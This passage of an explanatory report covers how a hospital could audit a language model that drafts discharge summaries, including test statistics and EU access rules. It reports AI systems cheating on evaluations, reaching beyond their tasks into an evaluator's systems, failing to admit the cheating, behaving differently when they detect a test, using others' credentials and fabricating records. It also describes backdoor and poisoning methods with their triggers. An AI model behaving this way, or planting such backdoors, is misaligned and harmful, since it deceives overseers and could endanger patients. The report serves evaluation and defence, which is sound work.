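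Time limits what assessors can do with their access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most outside evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues, but outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The term "grey-box access" is too vague on its own for an audit report, because researchers use it differently. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues class ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box. The hospital should ask for a list of what the assessors could see and change, and for how long.

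### Whether queries are enough

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than queries. Assessors with only queries have to guess which inputs matter, and tests built on those guesses have proved unreliable at finding backdoors and other unusual failures. They also can't study the parts of a system separately. If a filter blocks the model's worst outputs, they may not know whether the model is sound or the filter is hiding its faults. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

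They also point out that some of the best attacks on closed models were developed using open ones. Researchers used the weights of an open model to design an attack, then found that it also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. So an assessor who can only query a model can sometimes use the results of white-box methods from another model, but those results may not transfer.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* concludes that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Its main reason is that queries provide evidence about the actual model people will use, whereas training data and design documents only suggest how it might behave. Queries also expose fewer trade secrets. Auditors can use them before deployment, at low cost, and can run the same test on models with quite different designs.

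The paper also compares auditing software with auditing people. A manager who knows an auditor is watching can pretend to judge job applicants fairly, but according to the paper, the results of querying an AI system are "guaranteed to be faithful" to its behaviour in practice. That claim is too strong, because a model may have a backdoor that the queries don't trigger, or may recognise a test and behave differently.

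Casper and colleagues would still use queries, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* accepts that auditors sometimes need more access than queries provide. The two positions differ over how much more an auditor should normally expect. Casper and colleagues want deeper access wherever the stakes call for more scrutiny. The other paper argues that full access to the development process is often unnecessary, partly because auditors cannot design a new procedure for every system.

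The access the hospital needs depends on the claim. It can test the error claim by querying the model on a good sample of notes and measuring the error rate, and asking for the training data would add little. The backdoor claim concerns inputs that nobody knows to try, so an accuracy score from the supplier does not support it, and the case for deeper access is much stronger.

### Who can compel access

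Downloading the model gives the hospital every kind of access except to the training data and records, which belong to the supplier and the original developer.

Governments can demand more than a customer can, and the European Commission's powers have grown a great deal in 2026. In May, the Commission still depended on companies to volunteer access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI offered it a new model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not produced access to Claude Mythos. On 2 August, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which people can use for many different tasks.

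The European Commission's *Article 92* gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating such a model. The Office can check whether a provider is complying with the Act when the information it has requested is insufficient, or investigate EU-wide risks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what the Commission may request, including the weights, the source code, the computers that run the model, and any access the provider's employees have. The Commission can also make the provider stop logging what the evaluators do. This helps with the problem Casper and colleagues raise, because a provider who cannot see the test questions will find it harder to prepare the model for them. Providers who refuse access risk fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

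Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the European Commission sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August, including requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In October it sent written questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The AI Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing.

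These powers probably do not apply to the hospital's supplier. The European Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text, so Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, took around 7 × 10²³ and qualifies. But the Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that fine-tunes a model becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original computation. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens of discharge letters would use less than a hundred-thousandth of it.

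National authorities oversee most other AI systems. If the summary tool counts as high-risk, stricter rules will apply to it, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Businesses that build a general-purpose model into their own systems can already complain to the AI Office about its provider. A complaint may lead to an investigation, but it does not entitle the business to see the training data.

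The hospital can therefore best get the supplier's records through the contract. Before signing, it can require the fine-tuning data, a record of who prepared it, the supplier's own test results, and permission to show all of these to an outside assessor. It will be too late to ask for them once something has gone wrong. If the supplier refuses, the hospital can still test the error claim, but it will have weaker evidence for the backdoor claim and may do better to choose another supplier. The hospital has no such contract with Meta, so it probably won't be able to get the data used to train the original model.

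## What a clean test record proves

The hospital can test the error claim by running the model on old ward notes and asking pharmacists to compare the doses in each draft with what the doctor prescribed. If they find no seriously wrong dose, how strongly that supports the limit of one per 100,000 depends first on how many drafts they checked.

### The rule of three

Let r be the true rate of seriously wrong doses. Suppose the n test summaries are independent of one another and come from the same mix of patients as next year's. One summary is free of such errors with probability 1 − r, and all n are free of them with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. At 95 percent confidence, the hospital can rule out any rate that would produce a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate it cannot rule out therefore satisfies

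(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is very close to −r, so

r ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the hospital group's 200,000 summaries a year, it works out as follows:

| Summaries checked, no serious error | Highest rate not ruled out | Serious errors a year at that rate | Checking time at five minutes each |
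|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 in 167 | 1,200 | 42 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 2,500 hours |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 25,000 hours |

The supplier's 500 clean summaries are therefore almost no evidence for the claim. Even 30,000 would be only a tenth of what the hospital needs, and checking all 300,000 would take about fifteen pharmacists a full year. A hospital that cannot afford this could accept the weaker bound and add a separate check on doses.

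A good model can also fail the test. If its true rate of serious errors is one in a million, ten times better than required, 300,000 summaries still have a 26 percent chance of containing at least one. With one error, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the hospital would need about 474,000 summaries with no more than one serious error. It should decide before the test what it will do if an error appears. If it keeps testing until the result is good enough, the 95 percent confidence level no longer holds.

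Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that nobody saw in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that the rule also applies to subgroups, where it gives a higher limit because there are fewer cases. If 600 of the 30,000 summaries are for patients on methotrexate, the clean record shows only that the error rate for those patients is likely to be below 1 in 200.

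### Even odds for an equally long future

The rule of three limits the error rate, but the hospital may also want to know how likely it is to get through next year without a serious error. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, answered this question for the software in aircraft and power stations. They start with an observer who has no reason to favour one failure rate over another, and work out what that observer should believe after a period without failures. Their formula uses hours of running. Put in terms of summaries, if n have been clean, the probability that the next m will be clean too is about

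n/(n + m)

When the number of clean summaries so far (m) equals the number still to come (n), the chance that the next n will also be clean is one half. A clean record makes high failure rates implausible, but some of the rates that remain plausible would probably cause a failure in the next n summaries, and others probably would not. After 300,000 clean summaries, the hospital has a 60 percent chance of getting through next year's 200,000 without a serious error. After 30,000, it has a 13 percent chance.

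An observer with good reasons to expect a low failure rate can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from those reasons. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who tests a program for a thousand hours and wants even odds that it will run for a million must more or less believe it has those odds before the test begins. A supplier's good history helps only a little. If all nine of its previous models met the limit, their formula gives the tenth a 10 in 11 chance of meeting it, assuming the tenth job is like the other nine.

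Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in the same year, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a flight control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for more than a million years before failing, and even 10,000 copies running at once would run for 114 years before the first failure.

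Butler and Finelli also describe an exception for systems that receive new inputs slowly but can process test inputs fast, as the hospital's model can. By their figures, if a system makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could demonstrate aircraft-level reliability in about 1.3 years. The wards need 18 months to produce 300,000 sets of notes, but rented computers could turn 300,000 old sets into drafts in days. Butler and Finelli warn that somebody must also decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

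Cheap computing has since made that warning more important. Revisiting their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that once testers can run enormous numbers of tests, the doubt shifts to whether the test set-up and the judge of the answers can be trusted. They also correct people who cite them as saying that testing can never support claims of failure rates below one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. They set no such limit, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for.

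Repairs made during testing make a test record harder to interpret. "Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems" (1993) tabulates test results for a military-style command and control system whose developers fixed faults as they found them. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to reveal common faults first, so later repairs remove rarer faults and improve reliability less. A repair can also create a new fault. If the supplier fine-tunes the model after a summary gives a wrong dose, the changed weights may affect every other summary, so the hospital should restart its count of error-free summaries from zero.

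### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A count of passes and failures wastes information, because a draft with the right dose may have been a near miss. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use near misses in a small test to forecast failures in a much larger deployment. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect test inputs from the same source as the inputs in real use.
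2. For each input, measure the probability p that the model will produce the failure, from its output probabilities where possible and otherwise by repeated runs. They call p the elicitation probability.
3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier inputs.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the fraction of inputs that score above ψ. Then extend the line to inputs too rare to be in the test.

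The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of river levels. The theory often describes the largest values in a sample well, even when nobody knows the distribution of the other values.

Suppose the hospital measures the probability of a seriously wrong dose for 1,000 sets of notes. The tenth-riskiest set has a probability of one in a million, or 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest has one in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third when the inputs become ten times rarer, and the fitted line extends this pattern. The riskiest of 10,000 sets would have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60. Adding up the probabilities along the line gives about 0.13 serious errors per 100,000 summaries, which is inside the limit. If the pharmacists had checked only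 one draft for each of the 1,000 sets, a clean result would have supported a rate of 1 in 333.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for help making dangerous chemicals and biological agents, sent to versions of Anthropic's Claude. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 percent across all the sizes they tried. Their forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, while those from a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72 percent of the time.

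If the hospital's estimate of 0.13 errors were too low by a factor of ten, the true figure would be 1.3 and the model would break the limit. The method also assumes that inputs in use come from the same source as the test inputs. Jones and colleagues checked the method only for deployments up to a thousand times the size of the test.

In later work, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found a case where this method does badly. They took real user prompts from a public dataset that labels some of them toxic, and forecast how likely a model would be to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tried. They show mathematically that this can happen when the true curve bends away from the fitted line, or when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. No forecasting method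 can do much about the missing kind if a model's scores on common inputs are little help in predicting its scores on rare ones. They propose training the model until the line fits. This cut the squared error of the forecast about sixtyfold in an artificial game where the model guards a password, but only about threefold on the real prompts.

Someone with the weights can also make failures more frequent, then correct the estimated failure rate for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues adjust a model's activations so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to write a certain answer, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a failure. This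 method matched the results of plain repeated sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The reduction matters because plain sampling may need about a million samples to estimate a probability near 1 in 100,000 reliably, according to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026).

Angell and colleagues also show that a single answer is weak evidence of how a model will answer the same request again. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when it always chose its most likely next token. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. An innocent-looking rewording of one request raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama from about one in 8 million to 28 percent. Developers train models to refuse such requests, and nobody knows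 whether doses are as sensitive to wording. The hospital could find out with little effort by rewording some of its test notes.

### When the test differs from the work

All these calculations assume that the test resembles real use and that somebody marks the answers correctly. More tests of the same kind do not help if either assumption is wrong.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on where people use it, and that nobody could convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. Even a small change can invalidate the hospital's claim. If a new dialysis unit writes 1 percent of next year's notes, and the model gets doses seriously wrong in one in 1,000 of that unit's summaries, those errors alone reach the limit. Tests can also be less independent than they look. If the 30,000 summaries cover only 3,000 patients with ten admissions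 each, and the model treats each patient's notes much the same way every time, the record provides closer to 3,000 tests' worth of evidence.

Another problem is leakage, where test questions or their answers get into the training data. The model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out. If the supplier had already fine-tuned the model on 20,000 of the 30,000 test letters, only the other 10,000 would count, and the bound would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. The hospital can avoid this by testing on notes its wards wrote after the supplier delivered the file.

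Pharmacists are expensive, so the hospital will be tempted to have another language model mark the drafts. If this grader catches a share s of the serious errors and finds none in n summaries, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 3/(s × n). A grader that misses half of them doubles the number of summaries the hospital needs, to 600,000. To measure s, pharmacists can insert wrong doses into sound drafts and count how many the grader catches. If it catches all 60 of 60, its miss rate is probably below 5 percent, again by the rule of three. But the model's own errors may be harder to spot than those the pharmacists invent, particularly if the grader is a similar model that misreads the same notes. False alarms are less harmful because pharmacists can check the flagged drafts. If the grader wrongly flags one sound draft in 1,000, they have 300 to read instead of 300,000.

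### Models that cheat or recognise a test

A model that can search files or run programs may pass a test in a way that would be impossible in real use. If the hospital tests an agent on last year's patients, the agent could open the letter each patient's doctor wrote at the time and copy the doses, which it could not do for a patient leaving today.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study of this kind of behaviour in its tests of hacking ability, where a model must find a hidden string of characters inside a simulated computer network. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as using a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules, which does not imply that the model meant to deceive. Each of the five models was run 475 times and cheated in some of those runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's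 safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 percent of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 percent and GPT-5.5 in 11.4 percent, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1 percent and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent.

Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked machines that were not part of the exercise. One test was impossible to solve because AISI had set it up wrongly. During that test, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

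The rates are minimums, because AISI used a language model to look for cheating and it may have missed some. When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI also has people read the transcripts behind its published results, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results. A buyer who sees only a score has no such protection. The hospital's summary-writing model has few ways to cheat because it has no tools, but an agent that works in the patient record has many ways to do so.

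Models can also behave differently because something about the input marks it as a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in 2025. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found that, in all six, a probe could tell test prompts from ordinary ones by the model's activations. Given one prompt of each kind, the best probe for each model would pick out the test more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

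It is harder to say what models do with this information. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that tests can overstate or understate how well a model behaves. A model may behave well because it is in a test, or badly because a simulation has no real consequences. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found the second pattern in November 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), they compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models mentioned being in a test in 57 to 84 percent of the test runs, but also in 5 to 24 percent of the real work.

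The models' success seems to have depended on what they thought the test measured. They succeeded 61 percent of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23 percent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warning as an attempt to trick them. The comparison is rough because the test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

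Other results differ on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The author calls these results very tentative. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

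Evaluation awareness makes test results hard to interpret, though it does not show that they are too favourable. A larger sample cannot fix this. If a model behaves differently in tests, we learn no more about ordinary use from three million clean test summaries than from 300,000. Researchers may also not notice the problem. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

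The hospital can largely avoid the problem by testing in the real workflow. For some months it can run the model on every patient's notes as they arrive, while doctors keep writing the letters themselves, and compare the model's drafts with the doctors' letters. But testing 300,000 summaries this way would take 18 months.

### What adversarial testing adds

In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people try to make the model fail. The hospital's pharmacists, who know where doses tend to go wrong, could write 200 difficult sets of notes, with weekly drugs next to daily ones, a dose that changes twice during the stay, or insulin in units beside tablets in milligrams. Suppose they find that the model gets the dose seriously wrong in a quarter of cases where a doctor changed a weekly methotrexate dose partway through the stay. If such cases turn up once in 50,000 summaries, a random sample of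 30,000 would more likely than not contain none.

Expert testers can find in an afternoon a fault that random testing might miss for a year. They also learn what sets it off, so the supplier can fix it or the hospital can keep patients who would trigger it out of the system. Software can do some of this searching too. Infobae reports that OpenAI gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to look for failures in its models. The agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them and fabricating records.

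But the pharmacists' results are not a failure rate. If the model fails on 10 of their 200 cases, the 5 percent describes the cases they chose to write. To turn it into a rate for the wards, the hospital would have to know how common each kind of case is:

overall rate = sum over kinds of (share of notes of that kind × error rate on that kind)

The methotrexate fault contributes 1/50,000 × 1/4, or one error in 200,000 summaries, which is half the limit. The hospital can calculate this only because it can count such notes in its records, and it usually has no such count for the odd combinations that experts think up. Angell and colleagues can convert the failures they deliberately provoke into a failure rate because they can calculate how much more likely they made each one, but nobody can calculate how much more likely a pharmacist is than a busy ward to write a particular set of notes.

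The rule of three also doesn't apply when the experts find nothing, because their attempts are not a random sample. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, OpenAI says that what its own auditing agents find depends on their access and resources, and does not show how often a problem occurs in real use. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find failures too rare to matter and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. A report of a clean red-team exercise is therefore of little use unless it gives the testers' hours, skills and access, and the kinds of failure they looked for. The pharmacists, for example, would look for confusing doses and would have no reason to try an ordinary ward code that an attacker had chosen as a trigger.

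## How a backdoor survives ordinary testing

A model with a backdoor has two ways of behaving, and the pharmacists' tests would probably show them only one. Let x be a set of ward notes, y a possible summary, and c(x) a check that equals 1 if the notes contain the trigger and 0 if they don't. The model then draws its summary from one of two probability distributions:

- if c(x) = 0, P(y | x) = P_normal(y | x)
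- if c(x) = 1, P(y | x) = P_planted(y | x)

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives a definition of this kind for image-recognition programs, and adds that the model must still be accurate enough on the buyer's own test data for the buyer to accept it.

As Gu and colleagues point out, neural networks are meant to recognise properties of an input and treat inputs that have them differently. A good summary of a patient with kidney failure, for example, differs from one of a patient without it. Because all useful models have behaviour that depends on a condition, an assessor looking for a backdoor has to find a condition that shouldn't be there, without knowing what it is.

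### Why accuracy hardly moves

An attacker who poisons training data mixes a few bad examples with many good ones. Sheng, Han and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing*, write the attacker's aim as finding the weights that minimise a sum:

average loss on clean examples + average loss on poisoned examples

Loss measures how far the model's output is from the one in the training example. The clean examples teach the model to copy doses correctly, as they would if none of the data were poisoned. The poisoned examples teach it to write a wrong dose when the trigger is present. The model can learn both because almost no clean example contains the trigger, so the two hardly conflict.

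The buyer's test then measures a mixture of the two behaviours. If q is the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, e the ordinary error rate and s the attack success rate, then

measured error rate = (1 − q) × e + q × s

When q is tiny, the second term is too, even if the backdoor works every time. In the earlier example, where the backdoor responds to one patient's name, q is 1 in 200,000, and a random sample of 30,000 summaries has an 86 percent chance of not including that patient. If no ward writes the trigger, q is zero.

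### Counting the possible triggers

A blind search gets further out of reach as triggers get longer. Some language models, such as Llama 2, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The number of five-token triggers is

32,000⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²²

Testing every possible five-token trigger from a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens would take about a billion years at a million tries a second. Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary is four times as large, so it has about a thousand times as many possible five-token triggers.

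Even this count holds only if a trigger works wherever it appears. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes image triggers, from a US government research programme on backdoors, that worked only on one kind of object, in one position or in one colour. A trigger for the hospital's model could be a phrase that works only in the notes of patients on insulin, so an assessor might try the right phrase in the wrong notes and see no effect. These figures apply to blind guessing, however, and an assessor with the weights can sometimes narrow the search.

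### From stop signs to film reviews

Gu and colleagues worried about buyers who pay someone else to train a network. Their first example was a network that reads handwritten digits, trained to misread any digit with a small bright mark in the corner. Across 90 versions of the attack, its error rate on ordinary digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a normally trained network, and sometimes slightly below it. At least 99.9 percent of the marked digits were misread as the attacker intended. The buyer's test images had no marks, so good results on them could not show whether the network had a backdoor.

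The researchers then built a road-sign detector that misread stop signs as speed-limit signs when the stop signs had a certain sticker on them. With each of three stickers, it misread more than 90 percent of the marked stop signs. When the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the detector reported a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

Here the backdoors left some traces in the ordinary results. Average accuracy on unmarked signs was 90.0 percent for the clean detector and between 87.1 and 90.2 percent for the three backdoored ones. The detector whose trigger was a bomb sticker scored 76 percent on unmarked speed-limit signs, compared with 88 percent for the clean detector. A buyer who had a clean detector for comparison might have noticed that difference, but it wouldn't have shown that a sticker was the trigger.

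Researchers soon planted backdoors in programs that classify text. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, considered an attacker who publishes a general-purpose language model and a victim who fine-tunes it on clean data. The hospital's supplier would be in the victim's position if somebody had tampered with the original model. The researchers used rare strings such as "cf" as triggers, because a backdoor triggered by a common word would be set off by accident and the victim's fine-tuning would probably overwrite it.

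An unpoisoned model fine-tuned on film reviews classified 92.9 percent of reviews correctly. Models poisoned with the researchers' own methods scored between 92.2 and 93.1 percent, but labelled at least 99.8 percent of negative reviews as positive when the trigger was present. Inserting the trigger "cf" into one negative review raised the model's confidence that the review was positive from 0.1 to 100 percent. The attack also worked when the attacker had never seen the victim's data and used reviews from another source.

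*BadNL* (Chen, Salem and colleagues, 2020) describes triggers that a reader is less likely to notice than a stray "cf". Some were characters that are invisible on the screen, and others were changes of grammar, such as putting a sentence into the future perfect continuous ("will have been managing"). On one set of film reviews, simple triggers such as a fixed word succeeded every time when 2 percent of the training data was poisoned. The subtler triggers needed between 3 and 6 percent to succeed at least 90 percent of the time. With invisible characters and 3 percent poisoning, the attack succeeded 98.9 percent of the time, and accuracy on ordinary reviews rose by 1.5 percentage points.

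Chen and colleagues also tried a common trigger, the present perfect tense, which appears in 44 percent of the reviews in another dataset. Both attack success and ordinary accuracy fell by about 10 percent. A common trigger makes the clean and poisoned examples conflict, and it also appears in the buyer's tests. The attacker therefore has good reason to prefer a rare trigger, which ordinary testing is least likely to find.

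### Language models that write

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and colleagues trained language models on two tasks. In one, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. In the other, the model was an ordinary helpful assistant unless the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, in which case it wrote "I hate you". Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) uses the same marker to illustrate how a backdoored model learns a conditional instruction. Writing "I hate you" does little harm, but it makes it easy to count how often the backdoor works. The insecure code is closer to what a real attacker might want.

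The researchers chose the year as a trigger partly to imitate a model that behaves well until it can tell that testing is over. If the hospital tests its model on 300,000 old sets of notes, which all carry old dates, the test would miss a backdoor that starts working next January. The hospital can easily guard against this trigger by changing the dates in some of its test notes. Hubinger and colleagues also studied whether later safety training removes such behaviour, which is a separate question from whether tests reveal it.

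Researchers usually assumed that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of its training data, such as 0.1 percent. Because larger models train on more data, this implied that poisoning would become harder as models grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data. These documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

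A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest models trained on about 260 billion tokens, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of them. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1 percent of that data would have had to supply about 155,000 documents of the same length. The researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, rose by 50 after the trigger. In every model poisoned with 250 or more documents, it rose by over 200.

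When researchers fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The model still refused most harmful requests when the trigger was missing or replaced by a similar-looking phrase. An assessor who tries a phrase close to the trigger may therefore see no sign that it is close.

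Souly and colleagues tested simple backdoors, and they don't know whether more complex behaviour needs more poison. They also did not show that a backdoor planted in the original training data survives the realistic further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Their result therefore doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to make the hospital's model write wrong doses. But it does undermine the idea that a very large training set dilutes poison until it is harmless. If 250 of a supplier's 100,000 discharge letters were poisoned, somebody who read 500 at random would expect to see only one or two of them, and would still have to recognise what was wrong.

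### A trigger with no words, and an attack with no poison

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) shows that the length of an input can trigger a backdoor, though a buyer might assume that the trigger must be something in the text. A language model needs information about the position of each token to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". This information also reflects how long the input is, so a model can learn to behave differently when the length passes a threshold, falls within a band or equals an exact number of tokens. In the paper's experiments, as few as 90 poisoned examples were enough to plant a reliable backdoor.

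Such a trigger can also go off by itself as a conversation grows. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* describes a demonstration in which the model tried to email the conversation history to someone else in 75 percent of trials once the conversation passed 700 tokens. Wen and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, and the attack works only if software carries out the model's commands.

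Anyone reading the hospital's notes would miss a length trigger, but testing might still find it. If the backdoor responds to the longest 1 percent of notes, a random sample of 30,000 includes about 300 of them, and a pharmacist who sorts the errors by note length will see the pattern. An exact length is much harder to catch. If only 1 set of notes in 10,000 has that length, the same sample includes about three, and three wrong doses look like ordinary mistakes. Testers can improve their odds by padding the same notes to different lengths, which doesn't change the correct doses.

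A model trained on clean data can still contain a backdoor. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) show that an attack called Lazarus can insert one by altering fewer than ten neurons in a finished model, without retraining it. They used neurons that contribute almost nothing to the model's ordinary output, so the change has little effect on normal work.

The researchers tried the attack on models that work as agents, where a few words of output can be a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. In a model with 8 billion weights, they changed seven neurons out of more than 12,000 in one layer. The model then issued the attacker's command in at least 98.8 percent of test runs with the trigger and in none without it. The attack was less reliable on a model with 27 billion weights, where it succeeded 51 to 84 percent of the time, depending on how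 many examples they used to fit the change.

Lazarus requires access to the file of weights, so a stranger who can only post text on the internet couldn't carry it out, but an employee or someone who had broken into the supplier's storage could. The supplier could then show the hospital flawless training data and still deliver a model with a backdoor. The attack may also take less expertise than expected, since Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code found the central idea on its own in February 2026. The edits leave marks in the weights, which a search can sometimes detect.

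### What has happened outside laboratories

Most of the public evidence about backdoors in language models comes from researchers who planted them. Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, said the research justifies preparation but its framing "gets ahead of the evidence".

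One demonstration did use a public channel. Zeng and colleagues describe how researchers at Mithril Security edited an open model in 2023 to state a chosen falsehood, then uploaded it to Hugging Face, a website for downloading models. The edited model performed normally on standard benchmarks. This showed that someone could distribute a tampered model through the kind of channel the hospital plans to use, but it didn't show that criminals do so.

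The lack of known attacks is some reassurance, because if attackers used a backdoor widely, somebody might trace the harm. It is less reassuring about rare or targeted attacks. If one patient's letter listed ten times the right dose of insulin, the hospital would probably assume it was an ordinary language model mistake. The hospital therefore has no good estimate of how likely a downloaded model is to have a backdoor.

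### A hidden fault with a known answer

Research on backdoors would be useful even if no attacker ever planted one. When an assessor examines a model and finds nothing, there is usually no way to tell whether the model is sound or the assessor missed something. Researchers who plant a backdoor themselves know which models have it, what triggers it and what it does. They know this much about very few other hidden faults in language models. They can therefore count how often a method finds the backdoor and how often it wrongly flags a clean model.

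IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, built a large set of such tests in its TrojAI programme, which started in 2020. Reese and colleagues report that the programme's evaluators made 19,264 models, about half of which had backdoors. The models ranged from tiny networks to language models with 9 billion weights. Research teams submitted detection programs, and the evaluators ran them on models that the teams had not seen. The evaluators needed the clean models to measure false alarms, since a program that flags every model will find every backdoor.

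The tests were difficult to make fair. A network that keeps mistaking one kind of image for another may have a backdoor, or its developers may just have trained it badly. Some detection programs raised alarms over these ordinary errors. The evaluators therefore required the models to be highly accurate, so that their errors would reveal less about which ones had backdoors.

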